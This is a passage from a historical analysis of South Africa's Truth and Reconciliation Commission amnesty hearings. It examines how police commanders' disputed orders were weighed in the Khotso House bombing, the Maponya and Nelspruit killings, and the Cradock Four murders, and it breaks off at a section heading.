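De Kock's lawyer also raised a different possible origin for the operation. He told Schoon that De Kock had first heard about Khotso House from Charles Zeelie, an explosives expert in the Johannesburg police who wanted his help to blow it up, and that De Kock had sent Zeelie to Schoon for authority. Zeelie may already have known about the order from above, or the local police may have wanted to bomb the building before Botha spoke to Vlok. Schoon knew nothing about it, and the Committee's ruling describes only an order from the top.

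### How a misunderstood order helped both sides

The Committee could deal with the two bombings fairly easily because Vlok and Van der Merwe admitted ordering them. But on killings, Vlok, Van der Merwe and General Johan Coetzee claimed that operatives could have "misunderstood" the State Security Council.

Vlok explained this position when De Jager, another Committee member, asked why official documents had used words like "elimination" and "taking out". Vlok said that officials had written the documents in military language and that ministers had not been careful enough about it. He said he had since gone back to the documents and found that the tasks listed under "elimination" amounted to detention, but that the man on the ground would have taken the word literally. Vlok said he could not accept direct responsibility for killings he had not known about, but he accepted "moral and political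 responsibility" wherever an applicant said he had taken the words literally.

If a policeman had killed an activist, this explanation could help both him and his superiors:

1. The policeman had to show that he had acted in the course of his duties and within his express or implied authority.
2. He testified that he had heard or read the word "eliminate" and taken it as authority to kill. He did not have to name anyone who had ordered this particular death.
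3. Vlok confirmed that the word had been in use and that a policeman could honestly have understood it that way.
4. The policeman's lawyer could then argue that a mistake about methods did not take him outside his authority. In the Khotso House ruling, the Committee relied on old court judgments about employers and servants. Under one of them, a servant who pursues his master's ends acts within the scope of his employment even if he disobeys instructions about the means.
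5. Vlok had not meant that anyone should be killed, so he had not ordered a murder.

The Committee applied the rule about servants to men who had damaged a building on orders, and applying it to a murder would have been harder. But the policeman's account no longer conflicted with the minister's, and according to the two accounts taken together, nobody had decided that the activist should die.

The junior policemen's lawyers used their cross-examination of Vlok to strengthen this kind of defence. Booyens asked whether Vlok had expected the police to obey because politicians' speeches had created the right climate, and Vlok agreed. Jansen, who represented a warrant officer, established that his client could not have checked an order with the State Security Council. Lamey asked whether one of his clients had drawn a reasonable inference about the purpose of the Cosatu House attack, and Vlok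 said the inference was reasonable. Vlok's evidence helped these lawyers' clients, so they had no reason to attack him.

Vlok was less sure that the argument protected him. He also asked for amnesty for any crimes that policemen might have committed because of something he had said. De Jager replied that this would be a general amnesty, which the law did not allow. Visser already knew this, and said he was only putting the request on record in case Parliament amended the Act.

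The claim that the State Security Council never authorised killings may be literally true, but it does not rule out illegal orders given outside its meetings. By Vlok's own account, Botha gave him the Khotso House instruction in private after the Council had met, and nothing about it appeared in the minutes. Vlok said that he took Botha's vague instruction to make the building unusable as a request for something illegal, and that Botha congratulated him on the result.

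The Truth and Reconciliation Commission saw this double purpose in the three men's position, and rejected both that position and De Klerk's suggestion that renegades had carried out the unlawful operations. It concluded that the Security Branch's leaders had been involved in the operations, although it accepted that lower-ranking policemen had started many of them.

### Were the generals sincere?

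The generals had a better case than this conclusion suggests. Vlok, Van der Merwe and Schoon all testified that the orders for both bombings required that nobody be killed, and nobody was. If they set that limit when ordering a crime, they may also have believed that their general instructions did not authorize murder. Vlok and Van der Merwe also took all the blame for Cosatu House, although Vlok could have accepted De Kock's version and shared the blame with the president.

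The ANC also had a problem with misunderstood words, and a leader who talks about war for years may be truly surprised by what his followers do. De Jager said that Thabo Mbeki of the ANC, then the country's deputy president, faced the same dilemma as the police, because people had acted on his words without his realising it. Vlok quoted another ANC leader, Pallo Jordan, who had said in 1988 that people acting out of passion would do things contrary to ANC policy.

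The condition about loss of life deserves less weight than the generals gave it. Vlok did not know that Khotso House had a caretaker, who was in the foyer when the bomb exploded in the basement below him. Vlok read out an article by Bishop Storey, who had rushed to the scene. Storey wrote that the blast had injured 28 people in a neighbouring building, some seriously. The Committee's ruling mentions one injured night watchman and people across the street who suffered shock.

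Vlok sought amnesty for the operations in which he had forbidden killing. He told Cosatu's lawyer that he had never planned an illegal act before the Cosatu House bombing. His evidence about the two bombings may have been truthful and even generous, but it reveals little about what he knew of the killings for which he accepted only moral and political responsibility.

### What headquarters knew

A commander who used "eliminate" to mean "detain" would have learned that his men had misunderstood him as soon as they killed someone. Under the "need to know" rule, as Craig Williamson described it, senior officers could still learn the result of an operation. The rule would explain why a general could not describe how a man had died, but not why he did not know that his men were killing people. The generals therefore had to show either that nobody told them the results or that they tried to stop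 the killings once they knew.

The Northern Transvaal division's attacks on activists' homes in 1986 made the first of these hard to believe. Its commander, Brigadier Jack Cronje, also took part in operations himself. Captain Abraham Kendall testified that he and Cronje went into the house of the Chief Minister of KwaNdebele, one of the black "homelands", while Lieutenant Hechter put a bomb under the car of the politician Piet Ntuli. Kendall claimed that he had suspected "dirty tricks" but had not expected anyone to die. Kendall, who later moved to headquarters, also applied for amnesty for telling policemen in the Eastern Cape to petrol-bomb the home of the Reverend Allan Hendrickse, who had embarrassed the government's new three-chamber parliament by going to a whites-only beach.

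Headquarters also had experience of bombings before 1987. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Williamson Amnesty Hearing Ends* (1999), Williamson and General Coetzee sought amnesty for the 1982 bombing of the ANC's London headquarters. Schoon found the Cosatu House order unusual partly because earlier such orders had usually been for operations abroad.

Few senior people seem to have objected. Schoon testified that no politician had ever asked him to find out who had bombed the two buildings. In his amnesty application, which a lawyer read back to him at a Truth and Reconciliation Commission hearing (2000), Van der Merwe admitted that after one raid he had signed a recommendation for the participants to receive the police medal for bravery, and that his superiors had approved it. The Commission also noted that Erasmus, Brigadier Nicolaas van Rensburg and Major Hermanus du Plessis, who all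 had long histories of abuses, had been promoted and were working at headquarters by the end of the 1980s.

The medals and promotions count against the claim of a misunderstanding, because a commander who learns that his men have misunderstood him does not normally promote them. They do not prove that a general ordered any particular killing. The medals were for an operation in which Van der Merwe admitted a role, and an officer can be promoted for many reasons.

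### Blaming the dead

After the Khotso House explosion, the police needed someone else to blame and chose Shirley Gunn, whom they had identified as an MK instructor. General Jaap Joubert, who led the investigation, told Vlok that a witness had given a lift to two men and a woman with a heavy bag and dropped them near the building, and that an identikit picture of the woman resembled Gunn. The police also said they had found part of a briefcase in the rubble. In January 1989 Vlok approved a press statement that blamed Gunn, although he knew his own men had planted the bomb. The police later detained her with her child.

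Vlok apologised to Gunn at the hearing and said he had settled her civil claims for R70,000. He added that the police had wanted her for other reasons and would have detained her anyway. De Jager objected that it mattered greatly whether someone was detained for the truth or for an untruth.

Vlok said that Joubert had brought him the information. According to Van der Merwe, Vlok had also left Joubert to carry out the plan against *Cry Freedom*. Michael Bellingan, who worked for the police disinformation unit, Stratcom, admitted helping to spread the story about Gunn but said he had not selected her. Because Joubert was dead by then, nobody who testified had to explain who first thought of framing her, or whether the witness with the car existed. In August 1999 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999) announced amnesty for Vlok, Bellingan and the others, and the Committee was satisfied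 that they had disclosed everything relevant.

Blaming Joubert may have been entirely accurate, since someone had to run the investigation, but he was dead and could not respond as Botha did when Vlok named him. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1996 that Botha said he had nothing to confess and would not appear before the Commission. He still sent a lawyer, who corrected the wording of the alleged order and searched the minutes, and he gave his own version in writing. The Committee therefore knew which part of Vlok's story Botha accepted and which part he denied.

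The same problem affected a more serious case, Operation Zero Zero. This was Van der Merwe's 1985 plan to supply booby-trapped hand grenades, which he said the late minister Louis le Grange had approved. The Los Angeles Times' *Apartheid Killers Granted Amnesty* reported that De Kock and a dozen other former officers received amnesty for the eight deaths, and that a spokesman said they had made full disclosure.

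Most of these men could name a living superior as the source of their orders. Van der Merwe, who devised the plan, relied on the authority of the minister, Le Grange, who had since died. The important question was what Van der Merwe had told him. Le Grange might have approved grenades that he knew would kill whoever used them, or he might have heard only that the police would supply the activists with faulty weapons. He might also have refused. Had he been alive, he could have contradicted Van der Merwe on any of these points, or produced a diary or an official who remembered the meeting.

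Van der Merwe's account is more believable because he could have said that the whole idea was Le Grange's, since the minister was dead, and he did not. But if it is true, a minister approved a plan to kill people, and Van der Merwe knew this when he joined Vlok and Coetzee in saying that the State Security Council had never authorised killings.

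## Disputed orders and motives: the Mxenge, Maponya and Nelspruit killings

Vlok and Van der Merwe admitted ordering the Johannesburg bombings, so the Amnesty Committee only had to ask how much higher the order went. The men who carried out Vlakplaas's murders seldom had a superior who would admit to ordering them. When they applied for amnesty for killing Griffiths Mxenge, Japie Maponya and five men at Nelspruit, the Committee had to determine whether each killing had been ordered and whether it had a political purpose.

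### The murder of Griffiths Mxenge

In November 1981 a team from Vlakplaas stabbed to death Griffiths Mxenge, a human rights lawyer in Durban. Dirk Coetzee, who then commanded the unit, said the order came from Brigadier Jan van der Hoven, head of the Durban Security Branch. Van der Hoven denied any part in it. Coetzee applied for amnesty with two of his men, Butana Nofomela and David Tshikalange.

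According to Polity's *AMNESTY TO DIRK COETZEE GRANTED*, the Committee heard Coetzee and two other applicants in November 1996 and January 1997. A Durban court convicted the three men of Mxenge's murder in May 1997, and they were still awaiting sentence when the Committee granted them amnesty that August. In its decision, AC/1997/041, the Committee said it was sure that the "advice, command or order" for the murder had come from at least one senior Security Branch officer, but it left open who had given the order. The Mail & Guardian's *Coetzee gets amnesty for Mxenge murder* (1997) quoted the Committee's finding that none of the three had known Mxenge.

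That finding is good evidence against a private motive, since people rarely hold grudges against strangers. It is weaker evidence of an order, because Coetzee ran a unit that killed opponents of the state and could have chosen Mxenge himself or acted on a remark that nobody meant as an instruction.

Other circumstances make an order from Durban more likely. Vlakplaas was several hundred kilometres away, near Pretoria, and it often killed people at the request of a regional division. A visiting team would probably have needed local policemen to tell it about Mxenge. But an officer could have supplied an address without ordering the murder, so this suggests that Durban was involved but doesn't show who was in charge.

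Nofomela and Tshikalange, who took their orders from Coetzee, could confirm that he had sent them, but probably not that he was acting on orders himself. Superiors in the Branch usually gave an order to one subordinate in private.

The timing of the confession is stronger evidence that Coetzee was given the order. He and Nofomela described Vlakplaas's murders in 1989, years before the amnesty law gave anyone a reason to claim political authority, so he can hardly have invented the order to satisfy that law. Like anyone who confesses to murder, he still had some reason to say that he was following orders. The police were also denying the whole story at the time, so no general was offering an account he could copy.

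Together, these facts support the Committee's cautious wording but would not have supported a finding against Van der Hoven. The Mxenge family had opposed the application from the start, and its lawyer said he would challenge the decision in the high court, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hit-Squad Veterans Granted Amnesty* (1997) reported.

### Three accounts of the order to kill Japie Maponya

Japie Maponya was a security guard at a bank in Krugersdorp, west of Johannesburg. He was not a political activist, but his brother Odirile commanded an MK unit, and the police suspected Odirile of involvement in a policeman's murder. In September 1985 Johan le Roux, who commanded the Security Branch's West Rand division, asked headquarters for Vlakplaas's help in finding Odirile. An askari posing as a guerrilla got no information from Japie. The police then abducted him, took him to Vlakplaas and beat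 him for about half an hour. The next day De Kock, Willem Nortje and two others drove him to the Swaziland border. They took him about a hundred metres across it, where De Kock hit him with a spade and Nortje shot him. Nobody recovered the body.

All the applicants accepted these facts but disagreed about who had decided that Maponya should die. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's majority decision of February 2001 sets out three versions.

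Le Roux said he had agreed to an abduction and an aggressive interrogation, but had never considered what would happen if Maponya did not talk. The next day he visited Vlakplaas, just to see what the place looked like. There his subordinate, Captain Kleynhans, told him that Maponya had to be killed because he could identify members of the unit. Le Roux said he answered either "it is not my problem" or "it is not a problem", but could not remember which.

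De Kock said that before the abduction he had asked Le Roux what to do with Maponya afterwards, and that Le Roux replied that he did not want to see Maponya in Krugersdorp again. De Kock took this as agreement to a killing. The next morning he went to headquarters to tell Brigadier Schoon but could not find him. He then telephoned Kleynhans, who checked with Le Roux and told De Kock that the original decision stood.

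Nortje said he had warned Le Roux that Maponya might die during the interrogation or from his injuries. He said nobody had decided to kill Maponya before the abduction and that De Kock formed that plan later. Each man's account placed the decision with someone else: Le Roux left it to Vlakplaas, De Kock attributed it to Le Roux, and Nortje attributed it to De Kock.

The majority accepted De Kock's version. It thought that experienced policemen must have discussed what to do if Maponya refused to talk, since he had already told the police nothing on several occasions. It also thought that Le Roux could not simply have given up responsibility for an operation that his own division had requested. Nortje's testimony also contradicted his evidence at De Kock's trial, where he had described telling Le Roux's office that they would have to "eliminate" Maponya if he would not talk.

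Wynand Malan, the Committee member who dissented, found De Kock's version the least probable of the three. He pointed out that De Kock had variously described the order as a direct instruction to eliminate Maponya, the remark about Krugersdorp, and Le Roux's body language. Malan also asked why De Kock, if he had a clear order from a senior officer, looked for Schoon and then sought confirmation through a subordinate. The other Vlakplaas applicants had thought that the order came from headquarters. De Kock also intensely disliked Le Roux, who later became one of the generals De Kock expected to take responsibility for their men's crimes.

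Malan also defended Nortje. One of the most damaging passages the majority quoted came from an affidavit Nortje had made in Denmark, which De Kock's lawyer read to him at the trial. In the next sentence Nortje had said that they decided to abduct Maponya, and elsewhere in his trial evidence he placed the decision to kill after the assault. Nortje had told the story in Denmark, to the Goldstone Commission, at the trial and to the Committee, and Malan thought Nortje often reconstructed events instead of remembering them.

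The majority's general point is still persuasive. Policemen who abducted a man without disguising themselves had to consider whether they could ever release him. This makes it likely that someone discussed killing Maponya beforehand, but it does not establish that Le Roux gave the answer De Kock reported, which is the point Malan's objections address. Kleynhans was best placed to settle it, because both Le Roux and De Kock said they had spoken to him the next day, but nobody called him to testify at the amnesty hearing.

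Malan also questioned a timetable that all the applicants seemed to agree on. The hearing had proceeded as if Vlakplaas's men reported to Krugersdorp, searched the townships, approached Maponya, summoned De Kock from Mafeking and carried out the abduction all on 25 September. Malan thought this practically impossible and suggested that the work had taken three days. He traced the mistake to Nortje, who remembered seeing an entry for that date in his pocket book. If Malan was right, the whole group had accepted a timetable based on Nortje's misreading of an old note, without anyone intending to deceive the Committee.

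### Why the Committee refused De Kock

Although the majority believed De Kock about the order, it refused him amnesty for two other reasons.

It found that the murder had no political objective as the Act defined it. Maponya was not an opponent of the state, and nobody knew whether he could have led the police to his brother. De Kock, Le Roux and Nortje had decided in advance to kill him if he did not cooperate, because he could identify policemen and embarrass the Branch. The majority thought the killing "grossly disproportionate" to the aim of finding Odirile. An order from Le Roux could not help De Kock, because the majority held that all three men had made the decision together.

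The majority also found that De Kock had lied about Frederick Pienaar, the Security Branch commander at Piet Retief. De Kock and Pienaar both said that De Kock had stopped at Pienaar's house on the way to the border, asked about patrols and borrowed garden tools, and that Pienaar had stayed at home. But Nortje, Eugene Fourie and David van der Walt, the other three policemen in the vehicle, testified that Pienaar had come with them and that they had brought a spade from Vlakplaas.

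The majority could see no reason for these three to implicate Pienaar falsely. It also calculated that, on De Kock's version, the group had driven at least 250 extra kilometres at night for information he could have got by telephone and tools he could have brought. It thought a detour to collect a guide made more sense. This was one of the few points on which the Committee could check the testimony against physical facts, but Malan disputed even the route, arguing that the road through Piet Retief was better and that the detour would have added little more than an hour.

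Malan would have granted amnesty to everyone, including De Kock, although he thought De Kock's account of the order was wrong. In his view, an account could be truthful without being accurate. If De Kock sincerely believed that Le Roux had authorised the killing, he had disclosed the truth as he knew it. Malan thought two contradictory versions could both qualify for amnesty if each was reasonably possible and neither witness was lying.

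His approach is fairer to people testifying fourteen or more years after an event, but it makes coordinated lies harder to catch. Two men could agree on a false account, and a third man's contradiction would not matter if the Committee thought all three might be sincere. The majority's approach risked mistaking errors for lies. It treated De Kock's probable error about Pienaar as a lie without identifying a clear motive for it, even though Pienaar had already applied for amnesty for other serious crimes in which De Kock had implicated him.

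The majority granted amnesty to Fourie, Van der Walt and three men who had taken part only in the abduction and interrogation. It accepted that they had followed orders they could not question and had believed they were fighting the state's enemies.

### The ambush at Nelspruit

By March 1992 the ANC had been legal for two years and was negotiating with the government, and Vlakplaas was supposed to be working on ordinary crime. One of its informers, Ben van Zyl, was a former policeman who posed as a gangster, suggested robberies to criminals and then sold the information to the police. He met Tiisetso Leballo, who wanted to make money quickly and once tried to sell him baby powder as cocaine. Van Zyl suggested that Leballo rob the Nelspruit depot of Coin Security, a cash-handling company. On the first attempt the police waited at the depot to arrest the robbers, but a security patrol frightened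 the group away.

Van Zyl's handler at Vlakplaas, Frederick Holtzhausen, encouraged him to arrange a second robbery. Early on 26 March Van Zyl drove towards a line of waiting policemen. Oscar Ntshota, Glenack Mama, Lawrence Nyalende and Khona Gabele followed him in a minibus that the police had provided. Van Zyl accelerated away and the police opened fire. Afterwards the police planted two AK-47 rifles and hand grenades in the minibus, which burned after they doused it with petrol. One policeman parked his car in the road with a blue light to make it look as if the four men had fired on a roadblock.

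Leballo had stayed behind in another car. The police caught him and drove him in the boot of a vehicle to Penge Mine, where Rolf Gevers, a captain at Vlakplaas, shot him. They blew up his body, collected the remains the next morning and blew those up too.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission refused amnesty to all ten applicants. Their accounts of the shooting broadly agreed, and nobody disputed that the four victims were unarmed or that the police had planted the rifles. Several applicants had already testified at De Kock's trial in return for indemnity, which would have made it hard for them to change their account of the scene.

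They also partly agreed about the purpose. De Kock said he had believed that the whole group were trained MK members who planned to rob for the ANC. Others made similar claims, but under questioning they gave different reasons for the killings or could not explain why they had not mentioned the ANC before.

| Witness | Reason given for the killings | What emerged at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| De Kock | To fight trained MK members | Nobody had checked the information |
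| Holtzhausen | To get at Winnie Madikizela-Mandela, an ANC leader, and discredit the ANC | He had relied entirely on Van Zyl |
| Van Zyl | To stop Leballo from exposing him | Leballo did not know of his link with Vlakplaas |
| Nortje | To stop robberies and get Van Zyl paid | He had not mentioned ANC fundraising at De Kock's trial |
| Klopper | To teach robbers a lesson after a woman was shot in Witbank; he attributed this aim to De Kock | Two of his written statements did not mention the ANC |
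| Swart | To act against ANC robbers, one of them linked to the Witbank shooting | His application did not mention the ANC, which he said he had forgotten |

Almost all the political information came from Van Zyl, who had never met the four men in the minibus. Leballo had told him that he belonged to MK, and Van Zyl learned that Leballo drove for Madikizela-Mandela and assumed the rest. The policemen who repeated this were therefore not independent sources. Some of them may have believed it, especially the juniors who heard it from a superior, but it still rested on Leballo's boasting and on Van Zyl, whom the police paid for setting up crimes.

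### Where the lawyers helped one another's clients

On 20 August 1999 lawyers for other applicants cross-examined De Kock (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 1999). Lamey, who represented Van Zyl and Nortje, began with documents about the Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), another liberation movement, to show that it and the ANC had been forming a united front. Some applicants had described the robbers as raising money for one or both organisations. De Kock agreed with nearly everything Lamey suggested. Another lawyer, Francis, objected that Lamey seemed to be leading evidence on De Kock's behalf. The chairman allowed the questions but got Lamey to concede that the PAC resolution did not name the ANC as a member of the front.

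Cornelius, who represented four men he called "the footsoldiers", was just as friendly. In reply to his questions, De Kock said that his men had to obey orders and that he had acted in the police's interests and not his own. Each answer met a condition of the Act and helped both De Kock and Cornelius's clients.

The questioning became less friendly when it turned to the decision to kill Leballo. Lamey said Nortje remembered asking De Kock "What now?" and being told to get hold of Nicolaas Vermeulen, an explosives expert, and take Leballo to Penge Mine. De Kock answered that he had first asked Nortje whether they could detain Leballo or send him to Swaziland. De Kock said Nortje had rejected both ideas because Leballo could get them all into trouble. Nortje did not remember any discussion of Swaziland.

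Nortje described himself as a subordinate who passed on an order. De Kock said he had agreed to the killing after Nortje argued for it. The Committee's summary of De Kock's evidence, however, names Holtzhausen as the man who favoured killing Leballo. De Kock may have discussed it with both men. In any case, he admitted giving the final instruction.

The accounts of the planning also differed. Van Zyl said he expected the police to arrest the robbers until Holtzhausen telephoned him that evening about an ambush. Holtzhausen said that Van Zyl himself had asked for the group to be killed, and that he had already planned in Pretoria to plant weapons in the vehicles after the shooting. The most useful evidence of a political motive was the claim in Holtzhausen's written statement, which Lamey read from, that Van Zyl had spoken to Madikizela-Mandela about the robbery and that she would take part.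 Van Zyl, the supposed source of this claim, denied ever telling Holtzhausen this, and De Kock could not remember hearing it.

Vermeulen's testimony of 31 August shows how a witness could add detail to an order when retelling it. He said that Gevers had told him to dispose of Leballo at Penge Mine (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 1999). Lamey pointed out that Gevers had never been there, whereas Vermeulen had helped to blow up the body of the askari Mabotha at the same mine. Vermeulen correctly believed that the instruction to kill came from De Kock, but he conceded that he might have thought of the mine himself.

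Cornelius had written out Vermeulen's application by hand. Van den Berg, another lawyer, noticed that the two pages about Nelspruit and Leballo gave no political motive. Cornelius explained that a separate section set out the political objectives for all of Vermeulen's incidents. This was sensible in a long application, but it gave every killing the same general motive, whatever Vermeulen had known about the victim.

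### What Leballo said at the mine

The testimony conflicted most clearly over Leballo's last hours. Dawid Brits and Johannes Swart, both clients of Cornelius, said that Leballo had admitted under interrogation that he was robbing for the ANC. Brits maintained that Leballo had cooperated voluntarily until he died, and Swart said they had given him three beers. Gevers, who had also taken part, testified that they assaulted Leballo and learned nothing important.

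The Committee believed Gevers. It did not accept that a man who had spent many hours tied up in a car boot would have cooperated willingly. Brits said he started the interrogation because, as a detective, he was always interested in information, but he never looked at Swart's notes. It was odd that nobody gave the notes to Gevers, the senior man present, if they contained proof of an ANC robbery. Brits and Swart suggested that Leballo might have made the admission while Gevers was out of the room. The Committee called this "a shrewd but transparent attempt" to avoid the contradiction, and noted that Brits and Swart's lawyer had never challenged Gevers's version in cross-examination.

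Gevers, who had fired the shots, had little reason to lie about this, because saying that Leballo was robbing for the ANC would have strengthened his own amnesty application. Brits and Swart, by contrast, both said that Leballo was robbing for the ANC, which all the applicants needed to show.

The Committee found that none of the men in the minibus had belonged to the ANC or been a political activist. Leballo had belonged to MK, but the ANC had held him in a detention camp for most of his exile, and the Committee concluded that he meant to rob for his own gain. It also found that the police could have arrested the group, as they had planned to do the first time. It refused the applications because none of the victims was a political opponent, and said it did not need to consider the other requirements of the Act.

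The Nelspruit decision was harder on the junior men than the Maponya decision, which gave amnesty to subordinates who had helped abduct and kill a man with no political role. One difference is that the police were trying to find a real MK commander through Maponya. The men in the firing line at Nelspruit knew that no robbery would take place, and some had never asked who was in the minibus. But a sergeant who accepted his commander's word in 1985 did much the same as one who accepted it in 1992, so the two decisions are hard to reconcile.

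### Van der Merwe's defence of the generals

In 2014, after the government refused De Kock parole, an opposition politician complained that De Kock was in prison while those who had given the orders were free. Van der Merwe replied in *Eugene de Kock*, an open letter with an attached memorandum, that there was no evidence that a superior had ordered any of the crimes for which De Kock was still serving a sentence. "The only case where there is doubt was the Maponya incident," he wrote, and said the Committee had refused amnesty there because the order was in dispute.

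Van der Merwe was wrong about why De Kock was refused amnesty. The majority had settled the dispute about the order in De Kock's favour, but refused him because he lacked a political objective and because of his evidence about Pienaar. Van der Merwe also claimed in the memorandum that amnesty committees had found a political objective in all of De Kock's cases except Nelspruit, but the Maponya decision contradicts this.

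De Kock had a stronger case on Nelspruit. He did not claim that General Engelbrecht, his superior, had ordered the ambush. He said his authority to act against insurgents was implied, and that Engelbrecht approved the operation afterwards. Before the ambush, De Kock had submitted a false note describing an operation against weapons smugglers from Mozambique. He testified that when Engelbrecht reached the scene in the morning, he warned Engelbrecht of problems but did not say that he and his men had murdered anyone. De Kock said Engelbrecht understood him and told the men not to make statements.

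Van der Merwe went too far, however, in saying that "conclusive evidence" had disproved De Kock's claims about Engelbrecht. Engelbrecht relied on an affidavit at the amnesty hearing, and the Committee gave it limited weight because nobody had cross-examined him. The Committee found no persuasive evidence that De Kock had authority for the killings. This finding counts against De Kock's claim but does not clear Engelbrecht of helping with the cover-up.

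Van der Merwe's argument also depends heavily on considering only the cases for which De Kock was still in prison. Amnesty removed convictions for other crimes, so the remaining sentences came from cases in which De Kock had failed to satisfy the Committee. Those cases were a poor sample of the operations De Kock's superiors had ordered. Van der Merwe himself had passed on the orders to bomb Cosatu House and Khotso House.

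He defended the generals in the Maponya case partly by pointing out that Le Roux was still a colonel at the time. But the majority had found that Le Roux gave the ultimate authorisation, so his rank does not answer the complaint that De Kock's superiors escaped punishment. Van der Merwe preferred Malan's dissent, which rejected De Kock's account of the order and would have given both men amnesty.

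### Inferring an order without the applicant's word

One way to test a claimed order is to set aside the applicant's account of it and examine the other facts. In the Mxenge case, those facts are that three policemen killed a stranger in a distant city, as part of a unit that did such work for regional divisions. An order explains this better than the alternatives, although it could have come from any of several people.

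The remaining evidence on Nelspruit suggests that De Kock had no order to kill. He misled his superiors before the ambush, which he would have had less reason to do if he had been given authority for it. He had also arranged for Vermeulen to take the minibus from a friend with money troubles. De Kock denied that the insurance claim was the reason, but Nortje thought that helping the owner was a secondary aim. Engelbrecht's alleged cover-up does not show that there was an order, because the police concealed their men's crimes whether or not anyone had approved them. De Kock may honestly have believed that he could still kill insurgents on his own authority. If so, he had inferred this from the weapons the unit kept and from its past, and he then described the victims in a way that fitted that belief.

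The Maponya case falls between these two. Even without De Kock's testimony, it is clear that Le Roux's division asked for help and that Le Roux agreed to an abduction. Nortje's earlier evidence suggests that they also discussed killing Maponya. But De Kock is the main source for the words that supposedly turned this discussion into an order.

Even when a commander did give an order, he may not have had approval from above. In December 1985 De Kock's men killed nine people in Lesotho, and the Committee accepted that Van der Merwe had authorised the attack. His subordinates could rely on that authorisation. Van der Merwe had written in his amnesty application that the Coordinating Intelligence Committee, where security officials from several departments met, had approved the plan. At the hearing he said only that it had not objected, and he could not name the officials he had told. The former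 foreign minister, Pik Botha, and two former officials denied any such approval. The Committee refused Van der Merwe amnesty because he had not made full disclosure (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 2001).

Those three witnesses had their own reasons to deny approving a massacre, and the lack of a minute is weak evidence against approval because the government gave illegal instructions in private. Van der Merwe's account failed mainly because he kept changing it. The Committee observed that he tried to fit his version to other witnesses' evidence, and said he could not remember when it would not fit.

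## Two linked cases in Port Elizabeth: the Cradock Four and the Motherwell bombing

In December 1989 the Security Branch killed four of its own men with a car bomb at Motherwell, on the outskirts of Port Elizabeth. Three of them had helped the Branch murder four activists, the Cradock Four, in June 1985. According to De Kock, the men had been threatening to talk about the Branch's crimes.

Separate panels of the Amnesty Committee decided the two cases in December 1999. De Kock, Gerhardus Lotz and Nicolaas Janse van Rensburg applied for amnesty in both. Van Rensburg was second-in-command of the Port Elizabeth branch in 1985, and by 1989 he was De Kock's immediate commander in Pretoria.

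### The killing of the Cradock Four

Matthew Goniwe was a teacher in Cradock and the regional organiser of the United Democratic Front (UDF), a coalition of groups opposed to apartheid. The authorities had removed him from his post at the local high school. Fort Calata and Sparrow Mkhonto, also from Cradock, were active in the town's residents' association. Sicelo Mhlauli, a friend of Goniwe's, lived in Oudtshoorn.

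According to the Cradock decision of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, policemen in Port Elizabeth learned on the morning of 27 June 1985 that Goniwe would attend a meeting there and drive home afterwards. Johan van Zyl, who led the operation, waited by the road that night with Lotz and Eric Taylor. They stopped the car, took the four men to separate secluded places and killed them. They then burned the bodies and the car so that vigilantes would get the blame. Three black colleagues helped: Sergeant Amos Faku, Warrant Officer Glen Mgoduka and an askari, Xolile Sakati.

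The killers hid the truth from the police investigation and from two inquests. As Daily Maverick's *‘Cradock Four were not terrorists’* (2026) recounts, the 1987 inquest blamed "unknown persons", and the 1993 inquest, under Judge Neville Zietsman, held the police responsible. Zietsman did not name any individual. Six officers later applied for amnesty for the murders, and De Kock applied for amnesty for helping to conceal them.

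| Applicant | Role | Account of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Snyman | Van Rensburg's superior in Port Elizabeth | The minister, Louis le Grange, told him that a "plan" had to be made about agitators, which he took as an order to assassinate their leaders |
| Van Rensburg | Second-in-command | Snyman said that "the best must be done for the country", which he took as approval for the killings |
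| Hermanus du Plessis | Supported and approved the killings | Van Rensburg passed Snyman's order to him |
| Van Zyl | Led the operation | Van Rensburg and Du Plessis instructed him; he first heard of the idea about three weeks before the murders |
| Taylor and Lotz | Took part in the abduction and killings | They acted on an order from above |
| De Kock | Commander of Vlakplaas | He took no part, but afterwards advised Van Zyl to throw the gun into the sea |

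On this account, the order was passed down in two vague remarks. Le Grange was dead, and Snyman relied on his written application instead of testifying, so nobody could cross-examine either man about what he had said or meant. Le Grange's remark, as Snyman reported it, did not name a target either, so someone must later have picked Goniwe from among the UDF's officials. The Committee noted that the officers did not claim to have considered killing any other member of the UDF's regional executive.

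### The visit to Goniwe's house

Jacobus van Jaarsveld, who worked in intelligence at Security Branch headquarters, testified that the plan was much older. He said that in 1984 Craig Williamson had ordered him to find out whether the police could kill Goniwe. Van Jaarsveld went to Goniwe's house on a pretext, with Van Zyl and others. He reported that Cradock was unsuitable and that the killing should happen somewhere secluded. He dated the trip to 21 March 1984 because he had also helped to damage a car belonging to Janet Cherry that day, and nobody disputed the date of the damage.

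Van Zyl said he could not remember the trip. This raised the question of whether Van Jaarsveld knew him at all, since they would probably have met only on that journey. Van Zyl was absent when Van Jaarsveld testified, so Van Jaarsveld identified him from a photograph. The panel pointed out that nobody could have rehearsed this, because there had been little warning that the identification would matter.

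The panel thought Van Zyl's poor memory was deliberate. If he had denied the trip, the panel would have had to decide whether he or Van Jaarsveld was lying. Because he said he could not remember it, the panel could accept Van Jaarsveld's evidence without rejecting his. The photograph showed only that the two men had met, and Van Jaarsveld could say only that Van Zyl very probably knew the purpose of the visit. But a policeman is unlikely to forget inspecting the home of a man he later helped to kill.

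Van Jaarsveld's evidence also exposed a larger gap in the applicants' story. In their version, the order went from a minister to the commander in Port Elizabeth. Van Jaarsveld traced the idea to headquarters in Pretoria, fifteen months before the murders. That month, according to Daily Maverick's *1985 Radio Freedom Mbeki broadcast on eve of Cradock Four funeral played* (2026), twelve cabinet ministers attended a State Security Council meeting whose agenda included how to "remove" activists in Cradock. The ministers may have prompted Van Jaarsveld's visit, but the only direct link between the two events is that they happened in the same month.

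The applicants who testified denied knowing about any government committee decisions on Goniwe. The 1993 inquest had examined one of these decisions, an order for "permanent removal from society" issued shortly before the murders.

The army plays no part in the applicants' account, although the Department of Defence held classified documents about the case. Ellis (2026) reported in *Judge orders Department of Defence to explain ongoing secretkeeping of Cradock 4* that in June 2026 a judge ordered Thobekile Gamede, a former acting Secretary of Defence, to explain why she had not declassified them. The documents' existence suggests that the six policemen left out some of what the state knew, though the documents may not show that soldiers took part in the murders.

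### Why the Committee refused the six officers

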